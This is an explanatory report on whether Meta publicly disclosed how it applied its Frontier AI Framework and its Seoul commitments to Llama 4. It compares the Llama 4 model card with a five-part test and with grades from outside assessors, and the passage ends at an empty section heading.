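# Did Meta report publicly on applying its Frontier AI Framework to Llama 4?

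## What did Meta promise to make public?

Meta develops the Llama family of AI models and has released them with open weights, which means that anyone can download a model's parameters and Meta cannot take them back. In Seoul in May 2024, Meta joined other AI companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight voluntary promises about severe risks from the most capable models. In Commitment VII, the companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. Meta published its safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and released Llama 4 two months later. Meta promised less transparency in the Framework than in the Seoul commitments, so what it should have told the public about Llama 4 depends on which document is used.

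### The Seoul commitments

Meta made its promises at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations took part, along with companies including Meta (Jackson, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The promises are set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which had 16 original signatories, including Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. By then, twelve companies, including Meta, had published a safety policy of the kind agreed in Seoul.

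All of these commitments were voluntary. The text contains no penalty for breaking them, and no outside body is responsible for checking compliance. A reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". According to the same article, four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley, to open their systems to testing before deployment, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not yet given the agreed access.

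The first six commitments are about managing risk. In short, each company promised to:

- I: assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment, taking account of how well its safeguards work;
- II: set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close;
- III: explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within those thresholds;
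- IV: set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all;
- V: keep investing in its ability to do these things;
- VI: adhere to I to V, with the internal governance, roles and resources that this takes.

Under Commitment VII, the companies must "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above". A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both exceptions apply only "insofar as" the harm would arise, so a company with a good reason to keep one test protocol secret must still publish the rest. Commercial sensitivity alone is not enough, because it has to be weighed against the public benefit of disclosure.

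Withheld detail should still go somewhere. The companies agreed that they should share it, "as appropriate", with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body that those governments appoint. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, in Meta's case the United States. The public has no way of checking this part of the promise from outside. A company that publishes nothing may have briefed its government in full, or may have told nobody. (Under Commitment VIII, a company must also explain how outsiders take part, if they do, in assessing its models and its adherence to its own policy.)

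How much Commitment VII requires is open to argument, since it sets no format or deadline and doesn't mention individual models. The more natural reading is that, for each frontier model it deploys, a company owes the public some account, at least in outline, of how it carried out commitments I to VI. The company can decide how detailed that account is. A company could argue that publishing a safety framework is enough, because in the preamble the signatories undertook to demonstrate their compliance by publishing one before the next AI summit, in France. But commitments I to VI also involve assessing each model, checking it against thresholds and deciding whether to deploy it, and a policy written before a model exists can't report how those steps went.

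The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Commitment VII therefore applies to Llama 4 only if it met that definition. In a separate pledge, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, which includes reporting publicly on a model's capabilities, its limitations and the uses for which it is and is not suitable. An ordinary model card, the document that developers publish with a model to describe its training, test results and limits, can satisfy that item without mentioning catastrophic risk or thresholds.

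### How the Framework works

Meta published the Framework on 3 February 2025, in time for the French summit. In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta described the Framework as an outline of how it considers risk when deciding whether to release a model, in line with its Seoul commitment. A reader could therefore expect the Framework to apply to the next big Llama release.

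The method starts from disasters and works backwards. In version 1.1 of the Framework, Meta (2025) named six catastrophic outcomes that it aims to prevent. Three involve cyberattacks:

- a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows best security practice;
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can find and fix them;
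- widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale.

The other three involve chemical and biological weapons:

- the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill;
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people;
- the development by highly skilled people of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

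Meta listed an outcome only if it met four criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to it, with at least one step that testers can simulate. The harm must be catastrophic in scale. Existing tools must not already make the outcome possible in the form described. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. For each outcome, Meta described one or two threat scenarios, eight in all, in which an attacker uses a model to help bring it about. Each scenario comes with examples of "enabling capabilities", the skills a model would need. For the corporate break-in, the example is solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. Meta did not publish the detailed steps of the scenarios, saying it wanted to understand better how to balance transparency and security. Commitment VII allows this sort of withholding.

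A model goes through roughly six steps on its way to release. Staff first compare the planned model's expected capabilities, intended uses and computing needs with those of existing models from Meta and other developers. This gives them a "reference class" of similar models against which to track the new one. They also run threat modelling exercises, workshops in which experts look for outcomes or scenarios missing from the Framework. Meta holds these periodically, and ahead of time for a model it expects to go well beyond the current frontier.

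Testing starts on an early version of the model. The first tests look for enabling capabilities, the skills that a scenario depends on. If the model is not good enough at them, testers can rule the scenario out, and training continues while staff keep monitoring the model. A model that performs well enough goes on to deeper tests of whether it could enable the scenario itself. These may include red teaming, where testers play the attacker, and uplift studies, which measure how much the model adds to someone's ability to carry out a harmful task. An uplift study compares people who have the model with a control group who have only existing resources such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models. Testers are supposed to allow for additional tools that an attacker might attach to the model, and they typically repeat the tests as training nears its end.

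The research or product teams then help review the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, with reviewers from other disciplines joining as needed. A leadership team reads the result and asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release.

The outcome of all this is a risk tier, and the tier decides what Meta may do with the model.

| Tier | What puts a model there | What follows |
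|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Meta may release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the form of release |
| High | It gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and works to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk | Meta stops development, limits access to a few experts, and looks for safeguards and for other barriers to the catastrophe |

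Meta defines "uniquely enable" strictly, to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. If Meta finds that a further barrier still stands between the scenario and the catastrophe, it adds new scenarios to the Framework and repeats its assessment, and the model can then move down from the critical tier to high.

Meta sets no numerical cut-offs between the tiers. It states in footnotes that the science of evaluation is too immature for fixed measures of uplift or of sufficient performance on the enabling capabilities. Instead, experts weigh the evidence, and senior decision-makers approve the final judgement on uplift. Meta's description of the science seems fair for early 2025, but relying on judgement means that outsiders can't work out a released model's tier by testing it, as they could with numerical cut-offs, and only the people who assigned the tier can explain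 it.

If Meta applied the Framework to a model it released, one can infer that the model was in the moderate tier, which is the lowest and the only one that permits release. The release doesn't show whether the model was moderate from the beginning or became so after Meta added safeguards. The difference matters for open-weight models because people who download them can try to train the safeguards away.

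### What the Framework leaves out

The Framework's short section on transparency is mostly about releasing models openly. Meta argues that sharing model weights, research papers and model cards shows people how a model works, and that open release lets the wider community assess its capabilities independently. Researchers can examine an open model in ways that a closed one does not permit. But this tells them how the model behaves after a release that nobody can undo, not which scenarios Meta tested beforehand, what it found or why it judged the risk acceptable, which are the subjects of Commitment VII.

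Meta wrote of its own disclosures that it plans to continue sharing "relevant information about how we develop and evaluate our models responsibly", through model cards, research papers and guides for developers. The wording is loose. Meta plans only to continue an existing practice, it decides what is relevant, and information about how it evaluates its models need not include the results. Meta does not commit anywhere in the section to publishing a model's tier, its results on the threat scenarios or the reasons for releasing it.

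Other companies were more specific about what they would publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of 12 developers, and gave Meta 50% for public disclosure of risks, against 75% for OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had committed to releasing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasoning for the deployment decision, at least for major deployments. Microsoft had committed to publishing a model's risk classification. Meta's policy covered the risk domains and promised model documentation, but gave less detail about what risk information the public would get. The scores measure only written promises, so a company with a vague policy might still report in detail, but they do show that a more definite promise was possible. Meta made one in April 2026, when it replaced the Framework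 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and committed to publishing reports with test results, tiers and reasons for deployment.

The change log of that later document has no entry for a change from version 1.0 to 1.1. Meta listed only an "initial version" of 3 February 2025 and then version 2.0. Outsiders usually cite version 1.1, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives version 1.1 the same February date, and in that version Meta still calls the policy its "first iteration". The most likely explanation is that the revision was minor, but this cannot be confirmed from Meta's log. The signatories in Seoul had promised public updates, with reasons, when their approaches changed.

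Version 1.1 has a more important inconsistency about which models it covers. In the introduction, Meta applies the Framework to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as in the Seoul definition. The appendix defines frontier AI as only models that "exceed" them. A new model that only matched the most advanced models would therefore be covered under the introduction's wording but not the appendix's.

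### A test for a public report

Commitment VII and the steps of the Framework together give a fairly concrete idea of what a public report on a model would contain. It need not be long, and it could leave out attack details or real trade secrets. It would do five things:

1. Name the Framework and state that Meta applied it to the model.
2. Identify the threat scenarios that Meta tested and describe the tests, as evidence of the risk assessment in Commitment I.
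3. Give the results, in enough detail for a reader to see what the conclusion rests on.
4. State the risk tier, which is the threshold check in Commitment II.
5. Explain why the residual risk was low enough for release, the decision that Commitment IV governs.

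## What did Meta publish about Llama 4?

Meta released Llama 4 with a model card, a launch post and a set of protection tools. In the card, it described tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. It gave a one-sentence conclusion about cyberattacks but no conclusion about chemical or biological weapons. Meta did not mention the Frontier AI Framework or state a risk tier in either the card or the post.

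### The release and its documents

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which accept text and images and produce text and code. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta also previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs, but did not release Behemoth's weights.

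Most of the launch post is about performance and training. In the short part on safety, Meta wrote that it aimed to mitigate "the most severe risks" and described its methods in general terms. It filtered the training data, added safety examples later in training, and used automated and human testers to attack the model. In one new method, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, a program plays a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. Meta did not report what this testing found. The only figures in the safety discussion concern political bias. For example, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.

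The protection tools are separate programs that developers can run alongside a Llama model. Llama Guard checks prompts and responses for hazardous content, Prompt Guard detects attempts to manipulate the model, and Code Shield filters insecure code. Meta also offers CyberSecEval, a set of security tests that developers can run. These tools are useful to a company building a chatbot, but they don't stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights, because the attacker can run the model without them.

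The model card has the most detail. NVIDIA, which hosts the model for its own customers, reproduces most of the card's text in *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025). In the card, Meta gives the models' size, training data, carbon emissions and benchmark scores, and describes its safeguards, including work to make Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests and sound less preachy. Meta says it developed Llama 4 according to its *Developer Use Guide: AI Protections*, which advises companies that build on Llama, and it cites the same guide in the launch post. Meta does not mention the Framework there, though it was only two months old and that would have been a natural place for it.

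Meta did not follow up with a technical paper, although in the Framework it had referred readers to its Llama research papers for details of the safeguards on earlier releases. In September 2025, OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, an entry in a European index of how open AI models are, listed neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper. *The Llama 4 Herd*, which appeared in January 2026, looks like the missing paper and has a long list of contributors in its appendix, but a note on its first page describes it as an independent synthesis of public material and "not an official Meta publication". In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* product page had benchmark scores and links to the protection tools, but no paper, no tier and no mention of the Framework.

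### The card's section on critical risks

The closest Meta came to reporting on the Framework was the "Critical Risks" section of the model card, which covers weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. Only the parts on weapons and cyberattacks are relevant here, because child safety isn't among the Framework's six catastrophic outcomes.

The two-sentence part on weapons covers only chemical and biological weapons, although its heading also mentions radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out attacks. It also ran red-teaming exercises and checked for violations of its content policies. Meta gives no results in this part.

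Meta asked whether the model meaningfully increases an attacker's ability. This was the right question, because that increase, or uplift, separates the Framework's moderate tier from its high tier. But Meta does not make clear how it tested for uplift. The tests could have been experiments with human participants or a set of exam questions for the model. Meta does not describe a comparison group or separate novices from experts, although the Framework's five chemical and biological scenarios depend on that distinction. The red-team specialisms it lists elsewhere in the card include cybersecurity and machine learning but not biology or chemistry, so the experts who designed the weapons tests presumably contributed in some other way. The *Meta Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found no disclosure of any outside organisation that had tested the model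 before release.

The content policy checks are also weaker evidence for an open-weight model than for a closed one. They measure how often the model produces forbidden material, but an attacker who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. For tests of common uses such as chatbots, Meta ran Llama with Llama Guard 3, which filters prompts and responses. Meta did not say whether the weapons tests also used the filter.

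Meta reported more about cyberattacks. It held threat modelling exercises to identify the capabilities a model would need to automate attacks or make human attackers faster and more skilled. It then found or built challenges to test for those capabilities, and ran them on Llama 4 and "peer models". It concentrated on the abilities to automate cyberattacks, find and exploit vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows. These correspond fairly well to the Framework's cyber scenarios of automated break-ins, exploits and scams.

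This part of the card ends by concluding that "Llama 4 models do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Stanford CRFM quotes the sentence from the card in Meta's own repository, but it is missing from NVIDIA's copy and from the adapted version in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. It is unclear why. Meta may have added the sentence after the two companies took their copies, or the companies may have worked from a different version. A developer who relied on either copy would have found no conclusion about catastrophic risk.

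Even the full sentence does not place Llama 4 in a risk tier. In it, Meta says Llama 4 could not plausibly enable a catastrophe, which would rule out the critical tier. But the sentence could also be true of a model in the high tier, which gives an attacker significant help without enabling any threat scenario. Meta reported the emissions from training to the nearest ton, but it gave no test figures, such as how many challenges Llama 4 solved or how the peer models did.

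### How the documents compare with the five-part test

| A public report would | What Meta published about Llama 4 | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the Framework and state that Meta applied it | No mention in the card or the launch post | No |
| Identify the threat scenarios and describe the tests | An outline of the cyber tests and two sentences on the chemical and biological tests; no scenarios named | Partly |
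| Give the results | A one-sentence conclusion on cyber; nothing on chemical and biological weapons | Partly, for cyber only |
| State the risk tier | No tier | No |
| Explain why the residual risk was low enough for release | No explanation beyond the cyber conclusion | No |

The wording of the card suggests that Meta carried out at least some of the Framework's process. The card uses the Framework's term "threat scenario". It also describes identifying the capabilities an attack would need and then testing for them, which is how the Framework's assessment begins. The comparison of Llama 4 with peer models resembles the Framework's use of a reference class. Most likely, people following the Framework, or a draft of it, ran the cyber tests, and someone then summarised them for the card without naming the policy. But this is a guess based on vocabulary, and similar words could have come from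 the threat modelling Meta was doing before it published the Framework.

The Framework allows the release of moderate models only, so readers can infer Llama 4's missing tier from its release if they assume that Meta applied the Framework. A report would establish whether it did. The release would have looked the same from outside if Meta had decided that Llama 4 was outside the Framework's scope or had skipped part of the process.

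Readers also learn nothing about the evidence from this inference, because the answer is "moderate" for every model that Meta releases, however good or bad the testing was. If Meta published a tier, it would be responsible for that claim. If outside researchers later found that Llama 4 gave novices significant help with a biological weapon, they could compare that finding with the published tier and ask which tests had missed the problem. Without a published tier, Meta has made no claim about biological risk that the finding could contradict.

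The moderate tier could still have been right. Meta measures uplift against existing resources, including other AI models. In the launch post, Meta put Maverick level with DeepSeek v3 in reasoning and coding, and anyone could already download that model. A model about as capable as one already in circulation is unlikely to add much to an attacker's abilities. Meta could have made this respectable argument for release in a paragraph.

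### Was Llama 4 frontier AI?

A defender of Meta could argue that it had nothing to report, because the Framework and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI and Llama 4 was not capable enough to qualify. This argument is stronger than it may sound.

One way to judge it is by the computing power used in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The Llama 4 models are "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. In Maverick, 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active, which gives 6 × 17 billion parameters × 22 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

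| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Behemoth (unreleased) | 288 billion | at least 30 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Meta's figures for computing time make these estimates credible. It reported 5.0 million GPU hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. By these estimates, each GPU would have performed roughly 230 to 260 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate that is lower than the 390 trillion Meta reported for Behemoth.

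Outside observers estimated that the largest models of that spring, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, took around 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If that is right, those models took about 70 times as much computation as Scout and more than 130 times as much as Maverick. The rule of thumb makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is, because it leaves out the computation used to train Maverick's teacher. Computation is also only a rough guide to ability, and DeepSeek v3 was a strong model trained with about as much of it as Scout. Still, with a gap this large, it is hard to believe that either released model was at the very front of the field.

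Meta's choice of comparison models supports the same conclusion. In the launch post, Meta compared Scout with small models such as Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of these were not the strongest models on the market. Meta did not compare Scout or Maverick with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in late March. Its most ambitious comparison was for Behemoth, which it said beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

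But Meta also described Maverick as an industry-leading chat model with "state-of-the-art intelligence", and it called Llama 4 "our most advanced models yet". If those descriptions were accurate, Maverick at least matched the most advanced models in some respects, though outsiders soon disputed some of the launch claims. It would be hard for Meta to argue, after making these claims, that the model was too far behind to need a safety report. However, launch posts are advertising, and "best in its class" is a weaker claim than "best".

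The Framework defines its scope in two inconsistent ways. Under the appendix's "exceed", Scout and Maverick are almost certainly out of scope. Under the introduction's "match or exceed", Maverick is a borderline case that depends on how seriously one takes Meta's claims. The appendix definition is hard to defend as policy, since a developer that always came a close second would never have to apply its own safeguards. It also can't narrow what Meta promised in Seoul, where the governments' definition uses "match or exceed", so the broader wording applies to Commitment VII.

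Timing also weakens the defence. Meta wrote the Framework for "forthcoming" models, and its process starts at the planning stage, with the capabilities that staff expect a model to have. Meta therefore has to decide whether a model is in scope before it knows how good the model will be. If Meta planned Llama 4 as a frontier model, a disappointing result would not have cancelled the assessments already under way. The Framework also covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. Given the abilities Meta claimed for Behemoth, it should have been applying the Framework to that model in April 2025, while Behemoth was still in training.

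On balance, the defence is reasonable for Scout and arguable for Maverick. Its main weakness is that Meta made it in neither the model card nor the launch post. Meta could have explained how the Framework applied in one sentence, by saying that the models fell short of the frontier and that it had therefore not assigned them a tier. Instead, it published a section on critical risks that reads as though the models were within the Framework's scope.

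### Could the exceptions explain the gaps?

The other defence is that Meta had results but was allowed to keep them private, because Commitment VII makes exceptions for added risk and commercial sensitivity. Meta did not say in the card or the launch post that it was withholding anything for these reasons, but the exceptions could still apply.

Meta could fairly withhold some of the missing information. A detailed protocol for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could help an attacker. So could a list of the steps where Llama 4 gave the best advice, especially because Meta can't withdraw or correct weights that people have already downloaded. Meta could probably also fairly withhold the exact scores on some of the biological tests.

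The case for withholding is weaker for cyber results, because Meta had published such results before. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reported tests of the Llama 3 models and their contemporaries for eight security risks, including automated social engineering and autonomous offensive cyber operations, and was published along with the benchmarks. With Llama 4, Meta recommended CyberSecEval to developers but gave no scores from it in the model card or the launch post. Newer challenges may be more sensitive, but that would justify withholding the challenges, not every result.

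Neither exception could plausibly justify withholding Llama 4's risk tier. The word "moderate" would not help anyone build a weapon, and an attacker who wants to know what Llama 4 can do has the weights and can try it. As for the commercial exception, a rival who has read the Framework already knows that Meta releases only moderate-risk models, and would learn nothing from the tier about how Meta trained this one. Stating the tier would help people trying to find out whether Meta had followed its policy, who are the audience for Commitment VII.

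Meta could also have published its missing conclusion on chemical and biological weapons without disclosing anything new. Under the Framework, it could release Llama 4 only if the model gave no significant uplift, so a sentence saying this would have added nothing to what the release already implied. If the results were mixed, saying that the model helps a little, though not significantly, might arguably attract people seeking such weapons, but Meta could have left that detail out. It published a similar sentence about cyberattacks.

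## How did the Seoul Tracker, journalists and other assessors judge Meta?

Two groups of assessors examined what Meta published about Llama 4, and both found that Meta had named the risks it considered but had given no measured results. The Seoul Tracker, a report card on the Seoul commitments, appeared before Llama 4 was released, so its findings concern only the Framework.

### The Seoul Tracker

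The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, runs the Seoul Tracker. It graded the 16 original signatories on the safety policies they had promised to have in place by 10 February 2025, and announced the results nine days after that deadline. The highest grade was a B-, which Anthropic received, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete.

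The Midas Project did not give Meta's grade in the announcement or say which components Meta had missed. Because Meta had published the Framework a week before the deadline, the problem must have been either something in the policy or a lack of evidence that Meta was following it.

The announcement came more than six weeks before Llama 4, so the February findings don't cover how Meta handled that model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies. He also advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. They were one opinionated view of how good the commitments were as written and, where there was evidence, in practice.

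Johnston's more specific objection to the Framework was that Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston took this to mean that Meta would protect a model when doing so suited its interests, which it would have done without a promise. Johnston also saw nothing in the Seoul commitments that let a company drop a safeguard for commercial reasons. The objection is a good one, but it has little bearing on Llama 4, because the promise is about preventing theft of a model's weights and Meta gave Llama 4's weights away.

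Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that evaluates what AI companies do to prevent catastrophes, said the Framework gave no details on risk assessment. This is slightly harsh, because Meta does describe the stages of an assessment. But an outsider could not use that description to repeat an assessment or to tell what result would worry Meta.

Stein-Perlman also pointed out a loophole that would let Meta release a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available, because existing AI models count towards the baseline for uplift. The best argument for releasing Llama 4, the comparison with DeepSeek v3, relies on this rule. The rule works badly if every developer follows it, because each release then makes the next one easier to justify.

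Other companies' policies were also hard to check. Stelling and colleagues found that the commitments in the 12 frameworks they studied were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored only 54%, three times the median.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third in an annual series, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions range from training data and energy use to risk testing and government contracts. Meta's entry covers Llama 4, and a few questions match parts of the five-part test for a public report.

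Meta earned the point for disclosing which risks it had considered because of the model card's section on critical risks. It also earned the point for disclosing its risk thresholds because of the Framework. A company can earn the second point just by having a policy that discloses thresholds, and Meta earned it without saying where any of its models falls against them.

Meta scored zero for risk results. To get this point, a company must publish precise measurements for most of the risks it lists. The bar is not very high. In Stanford CRFM's sample answer, an imaginary developer lists five risks, including bioweapons design, and gives one number for each, the share of attacks on the model that succeeded in a public test. Meta did get the point for capability results, with a long table of benchmark scores from the same model card.

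Meta also scored zero for naming outside organisations that tested the model before release, and for disclosing whom it had contracted to evaluate risks. A company can earn either point by stating that there was no such organisation, so Meta lost both by saying nothing, and outsiders may still have tested Llama 4. Meta also got no points for reporting the effect of its safety training, which a developer would do by giving risk results from before and after the training.

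The entry's answer on risk results consists of the Framework's passage on residual risk and release decisions. Stanford CRFM replied that Meta had described a process without disclosing its results, and that it was unclear whether the process covered the same risks as the model card.

Meta probably supplied that passage. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own reports and gathered the information themselves for six companies, but Meta was not one of the six. Some answers in the entry are also written in Meta's voice, such as one that begins "We have classes of models". If Meta did write the passage, it responded to a request for Llama 4's risk results by pointing to the Framework. That would be the closest the assessments come to a statement by Meta that the Framework applied to Llama 4, and it fits poorly with the defence that the model was not advanced enough to be covered.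 But the passage only describes a procedure in general terms, and Meta did not say that its staff had followed it for this model.

Meta's total score fell by 29 points from the previous year, to about half what it had been. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the questions, which makes the years hard to compare, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new questions and lost six points or fewer. The fall is good evidence that Meta had become less open in general, but weaker evidence about its openness on catastrophic risk, which only a few of the 100 questions cover.

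### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta a D overall, with 1.06 points where an A is worth 4, and a D for risk assessment. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collect evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, grades the company from A to F in six areas, which are averaged for the overall score.

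The evidence behind the risk assessment grade is more useful than the grade. Staff recorded which tests for dangerous capabilities each company had reported for its flagship model, and how detailed those reports were.

| Model | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests | Classification under the company's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Figures | Figures | Yes, except for cyber, which has no formal threshold |
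| o3 (OpenAI) | Figures | Figures | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Figures | Figures | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Mentioned, no figures | Mentioned, no figures | None listed |
| Grok 3 (xAI), DeepSeek R1, GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | None reported | None reported | None listed |

Three competitors published the information that Meta left out for Llama 4, including how they classified their models of the same period under their own policies. This makes it hard to argue that security or trade secrets ruled out any disclosure. Those three models are closed, while Llama 4's weights are open, so Meta may have had more reason than their developers to leave out some biological scores, but not the classification.

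Meta did better than the three companies in the bottom row, which reported no such tests. The panel gave xAI an F for risk assessment. But the Future of Life Institute counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having reported substantive testing. It advised Meta to do more risk assessment and publish its evaluations in future model cards. The leaders' reports had faults too. One panellist complained that companies usually fail to explain how a test relates to the risk it is meant to measure. The panel also noted that no signatory of the Seoul commitments had set concrete, externally verifiable triggers for pausing development.

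The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December with evidence up to 8 November, gave Meta another D, with 1.10 points. The panel also gave Meta another D for risk assessment, again because its model cards, like xAI's, had much less detail than those of the leading companies.

This edition's entry on the Seoul commitments recorded that Meta had published the Framework but that "the extent of implementation is not clear". It gave Google DeepMind the same assessment, although Google DeepMind had reported far more about its models. It listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their policies, but only because they had said so in the institute's survey. The entry is therefore a poor guide to which companies kept their promises. It does confirm that people who looked for evidence that Meta was applying the Framework could not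 tell whether it was.

Meta had several chances to clear this up. It did not answer the institute's survey for either 2025 edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the first survey either, but both answered the second, leaving Meta as the only American company in the index that did not. Meta also sent nothing to the reporting scheme of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a questionnaire on risk assessment and other safety practices whose answers are published in full. Both were voluntary, and Meta may have had reasons to avoid a survey run by a critic, but it had less reason of that kind to avoid the G7 scheme.

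| Edition | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | D (1.06) | D | 5th of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.10) | D | 6th of 8 |
| Summer 2026 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4th of 9 |

Meta's improvement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came after it had replaced the Framework and begun reporting on newer models, so it is not evidence of a more favourable judgement of Llama 4. Meta's rise in rank also overstates its progress, because xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which had been just ahead of it in the winter, both fell below 0.9 points. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

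The overall grades cover much more than testing and disclosure. Meta lost marks for lobbying against AI laws and for leaders who play down extreme risks, and the panel criticised it for releasing model weights at all. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute also recorded whether each company's leaders had endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Someone who thinks open models are good for safety, or that the proposed laws were bad, could reasonably give Meta a higher overall grade, but would still have to agree that the Llama 4 model card contains no figures for the weapons and cyber tests.

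The Future of Life Institute admits that, because it relies mainly on public documents, it finds it hard to distinguish a company that tests badly from one that tests well and keeps quiet. This is a serious problem for judging how safe Llama 4 was, but it matters much less for Commitment VII, which was supposed to prevent companies from keeping quiet.

### Press coverage

When Llama 4 launched, the technology newsletter Platformer wrote about a different kind of transparency. Its article *Meta's Llama drama* described Meta as "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark" and as defending itself against allegations that it had prepared Llama 4 for the particular questions used to measure it. Platformer's *Meta gets rebuked over benchmark gaming* covered the same dispute.

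If Meta's benchmark scores made Llama 4 look better than it was, the model was further from the frontier than the launch post implied, and Meta has a stronger case that neither the Framework nor the Seoul commitments covered it. But outsiders' doubts about those scores also make it harder to accept Meta's conclusion about catastrophic cyber risk, which it published without any figures.

Later coverage focused more on Meta's safety record as a company than on Llama 4. Kulp (2025) reported on the winter index for Fortune and Tech Brew in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, whose headline listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest AI companies were weakening their commitments and noted that Meta had risen to fourth place.

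xAI's treatment in the press offers a comparison. In May 2025, a month after the Llama 4 release, Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the Midas Project's finding that xAI had failed to publish its final safety framework by 10 May, a date it had chosen itself. A missed deadline is easy to report, since a journalist only has to check whether the document exists. Meta had published its framework on time and had set no date for reporting on any model. To notice that a report on Llama 4 was missing, a journalist would have had to read the model card alongside the Framework and the Seoul commitments, and then decide whether the commitments required a report at all.

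## What has Meta reported about its later models?

Meta has reported on its later models in much more detail than it did on Llama 4. In autumn 2025 it placed a small coding model, Code World Model, in the moderate tier of the Frontier AI Framework. Since April 2026 it has published long safety reports on its Muse models under a new framework. Two of these reports give scores for Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison model but do not assign it a tier.

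### Code World Model

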